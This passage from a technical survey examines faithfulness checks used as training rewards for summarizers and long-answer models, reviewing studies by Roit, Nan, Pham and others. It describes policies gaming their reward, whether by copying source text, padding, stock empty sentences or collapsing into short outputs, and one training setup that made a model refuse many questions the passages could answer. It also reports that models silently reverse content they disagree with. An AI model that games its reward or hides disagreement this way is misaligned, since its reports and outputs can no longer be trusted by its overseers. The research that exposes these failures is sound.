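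The main reason is that the question writer copies the summary's errors into its questions. One summary mentioned someone collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years, but the article never mentioned the 15 years. To check the correct phrase "matchbox labels", a QA check might use the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't contain the answer, so the check marks the phrase as wrong. For Output A, the question "Which plant made its second round of cuts in a year?" would cause the check to mark "the Leeds plant" as wrong in the same way. In one set of unfaithful one-sentence summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained an invented detail, as did 45% of QuestEval's.

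This harms the score for the whole summary less, because the summary is unfaithful anyway. But a policy trained with penalties on individual phrases would often lose reward for correct words. It could also escape a penalty for wrong ones, because about 26% of the wrong words were outside the names and noun phrases that these checks cover.

Annotators wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths, but these located errors no better than QAFactEval's own. Long questions repeated more of the summary's errors, while short ones could be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" had several answers in one article. Choosing the best question for each phrase in hindsight helped, but that requires knowing where the errors are. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment checks instead.

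A QA check also needs a model that returns no answer when the source doesn't contain one. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 language models on questions whose contexts lacked the answer, and most answered too often. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the questions without reasoning and 57% with reasoning. Some of the answers were correct, which suggests that the models had memorized them. In a QA check, such a model could approve a true addition that the source doesn't support. For example, it could return a memorized "2016" when asked what year Zac Goldsmith ran for mayor of London, even though the article never mentions the year.

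### What judges already know

Judges can make the same mistake. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini true claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, along with articles that supported one or the other. The judge scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases when the article supported the true claim, and in 3.1% when the article supported the false one. The error is rare even then, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but the comparison isolates the effect of the judge's own knowledge, which most tests don't do.

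Most tests use sources that a model has no reason to dispute. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models asked to represent a document can silently leave out or reverse content they disagree with, and that none of the benchmarks it reviewed would detect this. A judge trained in a similar way might approve the altered version, though the paper examines models that write text, not judges.

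Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested the more recent judges GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each question, they changed one fact in the passages, such as replacing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games with a 35% rise. Models answered from the altered passages, and the judges compared those answers with the original passages. The judges caught 84.6% of the errors when an answer used only the altered fact, but 66.7% when it gave both versions. The second figure comes from only 45 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 79%.

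The judges therefore missed about 15% of the plain contradictions. This is close to the 14% of unsupported claims that GPT-6 Astra accepted in do Rosario and Atef's test, although the claims were different. The miss rate could be higher when a judge has only the source to rely on. The original passages presumably matched the real world, so a judge that had memorized the 48% figure could reject 35% without using the passage.

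Selvam and Ghosh found little evidence that judges overlook errors in answers from their own model. On the same answers, a judge caught errors from its own model 0.5 points less often than the other two judges did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than human ratings would predict. Their main result pools six qualities, including helpfulness, conciseness and faithfulness. A judge might favor its own style on some of these and still notice a wrong number. If a developer's policy and judge start from the same model, asking the judge whether the source supports a claim is probably safer than asking it for an overall rating.

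### Natural errors and long sources

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors using F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. All five scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, but below 0.7 on benchmarks of errors that arose naturally in answers based on retrieved passages. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. On one of the natural benchmarks, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the context was longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly two pages.

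Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, also found that longer or multiple sources made checking harder. They tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the average score hides this weakness. Each answer contained about 11 claims, so if a reward counts every claim equally, getting one main claim wrong lowers the reward by only about 9%, even if the check catches the error.

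Four of the six models, all of them open, also did worse when they received the question and the full answer along with the claim. This is a reason to test a check with exactly the text it will receive in training.

A reward also needs to rank outputs correctly. An output with four errors should usually score lower than an output with one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model add errors to correct answers in four steps. In one answer, the first step changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July to August, and by the last step the answer described America escaping Spanish rule. Methods that split an answer into claims tracked the decline better than judges that scored the whole answer. The comparison used correct reference answers instead of sources, so it is only indirect evidence about faithfulness checks.

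### From ordinary outputs to optimized ones

Even a careful audit measures a check's errors only on the texts it includes. Hobbs and Hinson froze GauntletScore before its first test claim and ran the test once, following a plan they had committed to in advance, which protects the result from tuning on the test data. But nobody had selected those claims for passing GauntletScore, whereas training against a check selects outputs that pass it.

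Suppose that one in 500 of a model's summaries ends with an empty phrase that raises the summary's score by 0.15, and that all the summaries would otherwise score the same. An audit of 1,000 summaries would contain about two with the phrase, too few to noticeably change the check's measured accuracy. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy would use the phrase in about 4% of its summaries. With a coefficient of 0.02, that would rise to about 78%. The audit's results would be the same in both cases, because they don't depend on how strongly the policy is optimized.

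Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge the objection that their empty phrases are odd texts outside the range the checks were built for. This is a reasonable defense of a check that only measures ordinary summaries, but a weaker defense of one used as a reward, because training can push the policy toward odd texts that score well. Still, copying and padding are more worrying than these phrases, because models already do both.

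The table lists each blind spot, the evidence for it, and an output that could benefit from it. The evidence on hypothesis-only shortcuts, copying and unasked questions comes from older checks, so it may overstate the problem for current checks.

| Blind spot | Evidence | Output it could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that usually signals entailment | Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues predicted many labels without the premise | "The plant made changes", even if the source reports no changes |
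| Copied text | FactCC and DAE followed density more closely than human ratings in tests by Durmus and colleagues | Output C over Output B |
| Padding with supported sentences | Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of unfaithful summaries by adding source sentences | Output A followed by the first sentence of the Leeds source |
| Phrases without content | Ramprasad and Wallace raised several checks' scores by 0.1 to 0.15 | Output A followed by "The document discusses" |
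| Errors that no question covers | Kamoi and colleagues found about 26% of wrong words outside names and noun phrases | "The Leeds plant reluctantly cut 120 jobs" |
| True claims missing from the source | GPT-4o-mini preferred them in 3.1% of cases with false sources, as Ramprasad and Wallace found | The Goldsmith summary that adds the year 2016 |
| A right and a wrong value together | Judges tested by Selvam and Ghosh caught 66.7% of these errors, compared with 84.6% for the wrong value alone | "The plant cut 120 jobs, or 150 by another count" |
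| Errors about long sources | F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | An invented round of cuts in a summary of a 50-page company report |
| A wrong main claim | Six models were less accurate on direct answers in tests by Niwa and colleagues | A long answer that gets the number of lost jobs wrong and the background right |

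## Training summarizers on entailment and question-answering rewards

Training a policy with a faithfulness check as its reward can make some of the check's errors more common. Summarization is the simplest setting for seeing which ones, because the outputs are short and the source is usually a single document.

### Optimizing human preferences alone

Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with ones the Reddit posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' approval fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually higher scores went with lower approval.

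"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model. The policy's summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a misspelled plea for help. In all of the first eight samples, something is "negatively effecting" part of the writer's life. Six mention a compromise that somebody tried or offered, though none of the human-written summaries of those posts do. In another sample, a girlfriend snoops, but according to the human-written summary she hides her online activity.

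Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The policy therefore used the input, but it apparently took little more than the topic and added stock phrases that presumably scored well for almost any post. One would expect this if a large part of the reward depended only on the response. Like Output A's second round of cuts, the compromises sound plausible in nearly any story about a dispute.

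This policy is an extreme case. With moderate optimization, the final policies beat the supervised models, which learn only by imitating reference summaries, on every quality that labelers rated. These qualities included accuracy, or how fully the post supported what the summary said. Preference training with careful labelers can therefore make summaries more faithful, at least in those labelers' judgment.

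The final reward models also responded to details. When labelers made small corrections to summaries, the larger reward model preferred the corrected version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But when a correction made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, versus 76.4% for people. Removing an invented detail usually shortens a summary, so this bias against shorter corrections would favor errors like Output A's.

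### An entailment reward

Roit and colleagues trained policies against their whole-summary entailment check. With P for the classifier's probability that the article x entails the summary y, the quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) = (1 − α) ln P − α ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

A larger α keeps the policy closer to its starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by P raised to the power (1 − α)/α and rescales the results. At α = 0.1 the power is 9, so before rescaling, a summary with P = 0.5 keeps about 0.2% of its starting weight and one with P = 0.9 keeps 39%. At α = 0.2 the power is 4, and the two summaries keep about 6% and 66%.

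The main experiments use XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts missing from the rest, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add facts that its source lacks. The policy and the classifier are both T5 models with 11 billion parameters. The policy began as a supervised summarizer and then trained for 20,000 steps on the entailment reward, without reference summaries.

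Two of the baselines used the same classifier differently. One discarded the 40% of training summaries that the classifier rejected and trained on the rest. The other added a phrase to each training article stating whether the classifier judged its summary to be entailed, and always used the phrase for an entailed summary when generating new ones.

For the human ratings, three people answered yes/no questions about each method's summaries of 100 articles. They had to answer "no" if they found even a slight fault. The table compares the supervised model, the model trained on filtered summaries, and two policies trained on the entailment reward.

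| Measure | Supervised | Filtered | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the classifier | 63.9% | 74.5% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Q² score | 41.1 | 43.0 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Raters: fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Raters: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
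| Raters: comprehensible | 99.0% | 96.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |

(The two policies also sampled words at different temperatures, 1 and 0.3. A lower temperature makes a model keep more closely to its most probable words, so α isn't the only difference between them.)

With α = 0.1, the share of summaries that raters found fully supported more than doubled. Filtering the training data with the same classifier helped far less, so much of the benefit came from scoring the policy's own outputs. The Q² score also rose, although it was not used in training. Q² checks summaries through question answering, so a policy that had only learned to exploit the classifier's errors would probably not have improved on it. However, Q² uses an entailment model to compare answers and may share some of those errors.

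XSum was an unusually bad starting point because raters found only 23.6% of its own summaries fully supported by the articles. A supervised model, at 27.3%, did about as well as the summaries it learned from. On Reddit posts, the classifier accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries before this training and 99.4% after.

### Why the classifier and the raters disagree

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the α = 0.1 policy's summaries, but raters found only 56.6% fully supported. The supervised model already had a gap of 37 points, so most of this 38-point gap existed before anyone optimized against the classifier. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

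Training reduced the share of remaining errors that the classifier could detect. Before training, the classifier accepted 63.9% of summaries and raters rejected 72.7%, so at least 36.6% of all summaries were accepted by the classifier but rejected by the raters. That is half of the summaries the raters rejected. After training, the same calculation gives at least 88%. These figures are approximate because the raters saw only 100 of the test articles. The classifier missed nearly all the remaining errors, so further training on this reward could have corrected few of them.

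Roit and colleagues examined the 39 of the policy's 100 summaries that most raters had found unsupported. In 28, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. Five contradicted the article and five contained larger inventions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, a title the article never mentions, though Roit and colleagues consider it correct. The classifier had labeled most of the small additions as supported, possibly because it relied on information from its training instead of the article.

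The policy still did better than simple filtering would predict. If training had only removed the rejected summaries and left the proportions among accepted ones unchanged, at most 43% (27.3/63.9) would have been fully supported, but 57% were. A likely reason is that the reward is graded, so training favored accepted summaries with a higher P, which apparently contained fewer errors. Grading seems to have helped here, unlike in the theoretical example where unfaithful summaries scored highest.

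This comparison isn't exact. It pools all the articles, although the proportions differ between articles. In addition, the supervised model used beam search, which compares several partial summaries at each step, while the trained policies used ordinary sampling.

### Fewer details or better summaries

The α = 0.1 policy wrote summaries 18% shorter than the supervised model's. Roit and colleagues found that summaries generally got shorter as α fell, and concluded that the policy learned to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies.

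To see what the policy changed, they followed its summaries of 200 articles through training with α = 0.2 and studied 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed. Some of these summaries changed in more than one way:

- 27 dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason.
- 16 changed the main claim.
- 13 replaced a specific statement with a broader one. For example, two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida.
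- 8 replaced one person or thing with another.

One summary originally reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park. The classifier accepted a later version that left out the suspected crime. The boy's age also changed from three to four, so at least one of the ages is wrong.

Dropping details and using broader terms both move a summary toward Output D, the statement that the plant made changes. A policy that had gone far in that direction would have missed the main idea more often, but raters found that the trained policy captured it more often than before. The policy didn't rely on copying either. Density, the measure of copying, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 1.21 and 1.42 for CLIFF and FactPegasus, two earlier methods for making summaries more faithful.

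A rough calculation suggests that shortening alone doesn't explain the gain in faithfulness. If every token had the same independent chance of introducing an error, cutting summaries from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would raise the fully supported share from 27% to about 35%, well short of the observed 57%. A policy can gain more than this by dropping the details most likely to be wrong, as a careful editor would.

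The ratings don't measure how much useful detail the summaries lost. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea, not whether it included important secondary facts. They also marked a summary as not concise if it contained unimportant details, so removing an invented detail could improve two ratings at once. Output C omits the managers' explanation but might do as well as Output B on these questions.

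### Collapse in a small model

Roit and colleagues also trained T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters using the α = 0.2 settings. The classifier accepted more summaries from both models than before training. Average summary length changed only slightly for the 770-million and 11-billion models, but the 220-million model began writing summaries about half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues describe as hacking the reward.

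The more capable policy exploited the reward less here, although one might expect the opposite. Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons. A larger policy may be better able to satisfy the classifier while writing a normal summary. A larger starting model may also assign lower probabilities to thin or copied summaries, which would make the KL penalty more effective against them.

A policy of that size can avoid the collapse. A 220-million-parameter policy in the main results averaged 17.7 tokens, and raters found 38.3% of a small policy's summaries fully supported, compared with 28.3% for CLIFF. Results depend on the training settings, so a developer who tried only one setting might see a much worse result. The main search for good settings took 24 training runs, each lasting about 17 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips.

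### Entailment and preference rewards on the same posts

Roit and colleagues also compared their method with published summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained policy, using the same set of Reddit posts.

| Measure | Supervised | Entailment reward | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the classifier | 94.1% | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Q² score | 74.3 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.7 | 26.6 | 37.1 |

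The entailment policy has an advantage in the first row because it was trained against that classifier. The Q² scores are a fairer comparison, and on those it leads by about three points. The preference-trained summaries were about a third longer than the supervised model's and scored nearly the same on both checks. Longer summaries usually make more claims, so the preference-trained ones may have contained fewer errors per claim.

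The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the entailment policy had 11 billion parameters, while the preference-trained one had 6.7 billion and started from a different model. The supervised column shows the starting point for the entailment policy only. Human raters did not compare the two policies' summaries.

### Entailment from a reference summary

Pasunuru and Bansal's earlier entailment reward, in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), didn't use the source. It took the human-written reference summary as the premise and averaged the probabilities that this premise entailed each generated sentence. They reasoned that the source entails the reference, so anything the reference entails must also follow from the source. They also tried the full article as the premise, but it worked less well, probably because the classifier had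 learned from short premises.

This reasoning holds only if the reference is faithful, and even then faithful claims can score poorly. If Output B is the reference, Output C's figure of 120 out of 900 scores poorly because "more than one in eight" doesn't imply it. If Output A is the reference, the invented second round of cuts scores well. Pasunuru and Bansal trained on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with bullet-point highlights. The highlights stay much closer to the articles than XSum's summaries do, so unfaithful references were probably less common.

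They also noticed that very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they added a length factor:

reward = average entailment probability × (tokens in the summary / tokens in the reference)

If length is counted in words instead of tokens, Output D would keep only 16% of its score against a 25-word reference. But the formula has no upper limit, so a 50-word summary with half of its sentences entailed would score the same as a 25-word summary with all of them entailed. The factor therefore replaces an incentive to say less with an incentive to pad.

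The effect on entailment was small. The average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, but training only on ROUGE, which measures the overlap in words and phrases between a summary and a reference, raised it to 28.2%. In a separate run, Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the entailment reward and a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. People preferred the resulting summaries for relevance in 55 of 100 cases and those of an earlier system in 34. Relevance covered importance, correctness and repetition together, so this result doesn't measure faithfulness.

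### Question-answering rewards for coverage

Several early question-answering (QA) rewards measured whether a summary contained important information, not whether its claims were supported. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a model to highlight words or short phrases in an article. They blanked out a name or another key word in sentences from a human-written summary and rewarded highlights that helped a network fill the blank. The total reward also covered fluency and length. An earlier version, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), used one such question per summary sentence.

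Arumae and Liu argue that highlights are guaranteed to be faithful because they come from the source. That guarantee is weaker for phrases than for whole sentences. In the Leeds article, a model could highlight "The Leeds plant cut" and "900 jobs", which together make a false claim.

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) generated questions by blanking out names in the article itself, so they no longer needed a human-written summary for this step. A QA model then looked for the answers in the generated summary. The reward combined the accuracy of the answers, the QA model's confidence in the right answer, and ROUGE, with weights fitted to human ratings of other summaries.

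Three people then rated summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10. The last row shows a policy that was also trained on the test articles, without their reference summaries.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE alone | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| QA and ROUGE | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| QA and ROUGE, with test articles | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

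Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE score but almost unreadable text. The summaries often began reasonably and then became nonsensical. Training with the QA reward avoided this and improved relevance, but the reward may not be the only cause. Imitation of reference summaries made up half of the training objective in the QA runs, compared with only 0.16% in the earlier work whose ROUGE reward Scialom and colleagues adopted.

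The raters didn't judge faithfulness, and the reward barely measured it, because questions drawn from the source don't test for unsupported additions in the summary. Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) included questions drawn from the generated summary, but according to Roit and colleagues, their reward checked the answers against the reference summary rather than the source.

### A question-answering reward for faithfulness

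In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021) compared the summary with the article itself. They estimated that scoring six candidate summaries for every CNN/DailyMail training article with QAGS would take 584 days on one graphics processor, so they first developed a faster check, QUALS, which took 66 hours on four graphics processors.

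QUALS uses one model that writes a question and its answer together. The model writes up to 60 such pairs from the summary, and a filter removes poor ones and duplicates. The same model then calculates how probable each pair would have been if it had received the article instead:

QUALS = average over pairs of [L(pair | article) − L(pair | summary)]

L is the average log-probability per token. Subtracting the second term keeps an awkward question from counting against the summary, because such a question is improbable given either text.

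In one example, a summary gave a crashed AirAsia plane the flight number 4U 9525, which belonged to a Germanwings plane that crashed in the Alps. The question about the flight number scored −2.615, meaning its tokens were on average about 14 times less probable given the article. The question about the airline, which the summary got right, scored −0.054.

Nan and colleagues first tried to maximize QUALS with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. After a few hundred updates, the summaries became unintelligible and QUALS could no longer generate meaningful questions from them. The team then switched to a contrastive method, which raises the probability of good summaries and lowers that of bad ones. For each article, the good example was the human-written reference, and the bad one was the lowest-scoring of six summaries sampled from the model. They kept only articles whose reference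 scored high enough for its dataset and whose bad example scored low enough. That left 6,492 of XSum's 203,540 training articles and 48,809 of CNN/DailyMail's 287,112.

| Measure | XSum, before → after | CNN/DailyMail, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 29.8 → 34.4 | 82.8 → 84.8 |
| FactCC | 23.6 → 22.4 | 68.3 → 72.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.0 → 36.5 | 41.2 → 41.2 |
| Raters: new summary more / less faithful | 18 / 9 | 18 / 7 |
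| Raters: new summary more / less informative | 22 / 9 | 42 / 22 |

On XSum, training on the good examples alone produced about half of the QAGS gain that came from training on both good and bad examples. Human raters also favored the new method, but they judged the two summaries equally faithful in about three-quarters of the 100 pairs from each dataset. On XSum, they favored the new method 18 to 9, a difference that by itself could be due to chance.

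The score from FactCC, an older entailment check, fell slightly on XSum. Nan and colleagues discount the drop because FactCC accepts only 21% of XSum's reference summaries, which they take to mean it can't handle heavy paraphrasing. But Roit and colleagues' raters found only 23.6% of such references fully supported, so FactCC's acceptance rate may be about right, although it could still be accepting the wrong summaries.

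Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023) used similar training in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, ranking candidate summaries by a combined measure of faithfulness and quality so that the two don't conflict during training. FactCC scores rose by up to 6 points on XSum and 11 on CNN/DailyMail, with no loss of similarity to the references. FactCC tends to favor copied text, but the summaries were no less abstractive than before, so copying probably doesn't explain the gain.

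### Comparing the two rewards

None of these studies trained the same policy on an entailment reward and on a QA reward. The closest comparison is between Roit et al. and Nan et al., who both used XSum and checked summaries against the article.

| | Entailment (Roit and colleagues) | QA (Nan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | T5, 11 billion parameters | BART-large, a much smaller model |
| Training | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | One round of contrastive training |
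| References during this training | Not needed | Used as the good examples |
| Human result on XSum | Fully supported: 27.3% → 56.6% | More faithful in 18 of 100 pairs, less in 9 |
| Typical change | Dropping or broadening details | Replacing wrong details with ones from the article |

The entailment result is more impressive, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the type of check. Nan and colleagues also got their best results from a single round of training, without scoring new samples from the updated model and training on those. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy trains against a QA check for a long time.

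The failed REINFORCE run isn't good evidence that QA rewards are unstable. As described, it had no KL penalty, whereas Roit and colleagues used one and gave their value network 5,000 steps to adjust before updating the policy. Scialom and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a QA reward, and their summaries remained readable. Both entailment and QA rewards might well fail without something to keep the policy close to normal text.

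Entailment rewards still take less computation than question-answering rewards, since even QUALS has to generate dozens of questions and answers for each summary. Nan and colleagues estimate that QUALS takes about half a second of processor time per summary and QAGS about 29 seconds. However, Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier has 11 billion parameters, so a single pass also takes a lot of computation.

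A QA check can indicate which tokens are wrong, as Wang and colleagues point out for QAGS. The Scialom and Nan teams both scored whole summaries rather than penalizing individual tokens, so their results don't show whether token-level penalties would work despite the faulty questions that Kamoi and colleagues found.

Roit and colleagues' policy often removed a risky detail, while Nan and colleagues' model often replaced it with another detail. For example, one original summary said that Wrexham had appointed Dean Keates as manager on a two-year contract, which the article didn't mention. The new version left out the contract and called Keates a former captain, which the article supported. This fits the raters' view that the new summaries were more informative. But the good examples were complete human-written summaries, so the model may have learned to include such details from them rather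 than from QUALS.

The new summaries still got some small qualifying words wrong. One article reported 705 leaked government emails and passwords. The original summary said more than 700,000, and the new one said "more than 705", which corrects the number but adds a "more than" that the article doesn't support. In another case, "at least two" dogs became "two". A question about the number can easily miss both errors, and an entailment classifier might too, since Roit and colleagues' reward accepted many additions that were just as small.

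All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none used a policy with more than 11 billion parameters. A current checker would probably catch more of the invented names and numbers, and a current model would invent fewer.

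## Training long answers on sentence-support rewards

A policy that writes several sentences has more ways to satisfy a check than one that writes a one-sentence summary. It can copy some sentences from the source, add easy ones or leave out difficult ones. The usual reward for such answers is the support reward, the share of sentences that a check finds supported by the retrieved passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show that a policy can raise this reward without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own. They propose a reward that gives no credit for copied text.

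### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie inside verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages. They call every other sentence authored. Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c of them copied and n_a authored. If the check accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, the support reward is

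R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a)/n

Writing ρ for n_c/n, the share of sentences that are copied, gives

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the check accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, R rises as ρ rises. To find out how large the gap is, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, before training it. Their check was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the MiniCheck models. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, it accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of authored ones. On ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, it accepted 97.0% and 76.1%. At those rates, the formula gives these rewards:

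| Share of sentences copied | Reward on ASQA | Reward on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| 40% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| 100% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The authored sentences are equally reliable in every row. A policy could also raise R by improving them, but raising s_a by one point adds only 1 − ρ points to R, so the gain shrinks as the policy copies more. The gain is 0.6 points when the policy copies 40% of its sentences and 0.2 points when it copies 80%.

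The audits found that many checks favor text that overlaps with the source, but even a perfect check would reward copying because copied sentences contain fewer errors. In the RAGTruth collection of model responses, people marked unsupported text in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones. The incentive to copy also affects best-of-n sampling. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the eight answers, the copy share rose for every model and dataset they examined.

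### Copying, empty sentences and refusals

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support reward in several ways. The table shows the results on ASQA. Exact match is the share of the reference short answers that appear in the model's answer. An empty sentence is an authored sentence that would pass the check with only the question as its source, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of supported authored sentences.

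| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

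With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers lost most of their content. After training, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. The policy had moved toward answers like Output C in the Leeds summaries.

Llama-3.1-8B moved toward Output D instead. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% under the same training, but its answers got worse. The most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

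A KL penalty kept Qwen's copy share near its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On the two hardest test sets, the Qwen models trained with the penalty declined to answer 44–76% of questions. As in the theory, the penalty did little to stop faults that the starting model already had.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the answer's copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a in each model's own samples, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The policy then declined nearly two-thirds of the ASQA questions. Its average support reward was still 92.0%, so the refusals must have averaged at least 88%, even if every other answer scored 100%. The check evidently accepts most statements that the passages don't contain the answer. Many of those statements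 were wrong. Across all models and test sets, the passages at least partly answered 47% of the questions that were declined under this method.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without sampling new ones, did less damage but still increased copying. The copy share rose to 44.9% even when the two answers in every training pair had copied almost equally. The preferred answer in each pair was the better supported one, and learning to prefer it was enough to shift the policy toward the passages' wording.

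These experiments used only one strength for each penalty. The researchers argue that no other KL coefficient would remove the problem, since the optimal policy favors whatever raises the reward at any strength. They are right about the direction of the change, but its size depends on the coefficient and on when training stops, so a developer might find a better compromise than the one in the table.

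### Credit for individual sentences

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the policy writes two answers to the same question. The first has three sentences, all supported, and gets a reward of 1. The second has one supported sentence and one invented one, and gets a reward of 0.5. GRPO gives every token in the first answer an advantage of +1 and every token in the second an advantage of −1, including the tokens in its supported sentence.

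| Answer | Sentence | Kind | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Leeds plant cut 120 of its 900 jobs in March. | Copied | +1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | Something happened at the Leeds plant in March. | Empty | +1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | Its managers put the losses down to the cost of energy. | Supported, in new words | +1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | More than one in eight of the plant's jobs disappeared. | Supported, in new words | −1 | +1.22 |
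| 2 | It was the second round of cuts in a year. | Unsupported | −1 | −0.82 |

The last column shows Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the remedy that Pham and colleagues propose. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied.
2. The check does not accept it from the question alone.
3. The check accepts it from the passages.

ASC then computes each sentence's advantage by subtracting the average credit of all the sentences sampled for the question and dividing by the standard deviation of those credits. Two of the example's five sentences earn a credit of 1, so the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest possible credit and therefore the lowest advantage in the group, which is negative whenever another sentence earned credit.

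Under GRPO, deleting the invented sentence could raise the second answer's reward to 1. ASC removes much of that incentive, because the supported sentence gets full credit whether or not an invented one follows it.

If the check gives a probability p above 0.5 that the passages support a sentence, the actual credit is 1 − ln p/ln 0.5, which rises from 0.26 at p = 0.6 to 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1.

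In answers from the untrained models, GRPO would have treated copied sentences and sentences in new words much as it does in the example. Of the sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have made 72% of the copied ones more likely, along with 59% of the empty ones. For sentences in new words, the figure was 76% if they were supported and 21% if they weren't. GRPO can therefore teach a policy to avoid unsupported claims, but it can't teach it to write supported claims in new words instead of copying.

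### Results with Authored-Sentence Credit

The main experiments trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each on five sets of questions. Three of the sets played no part in training. All methods used the same check and KL coefficient. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five sets:

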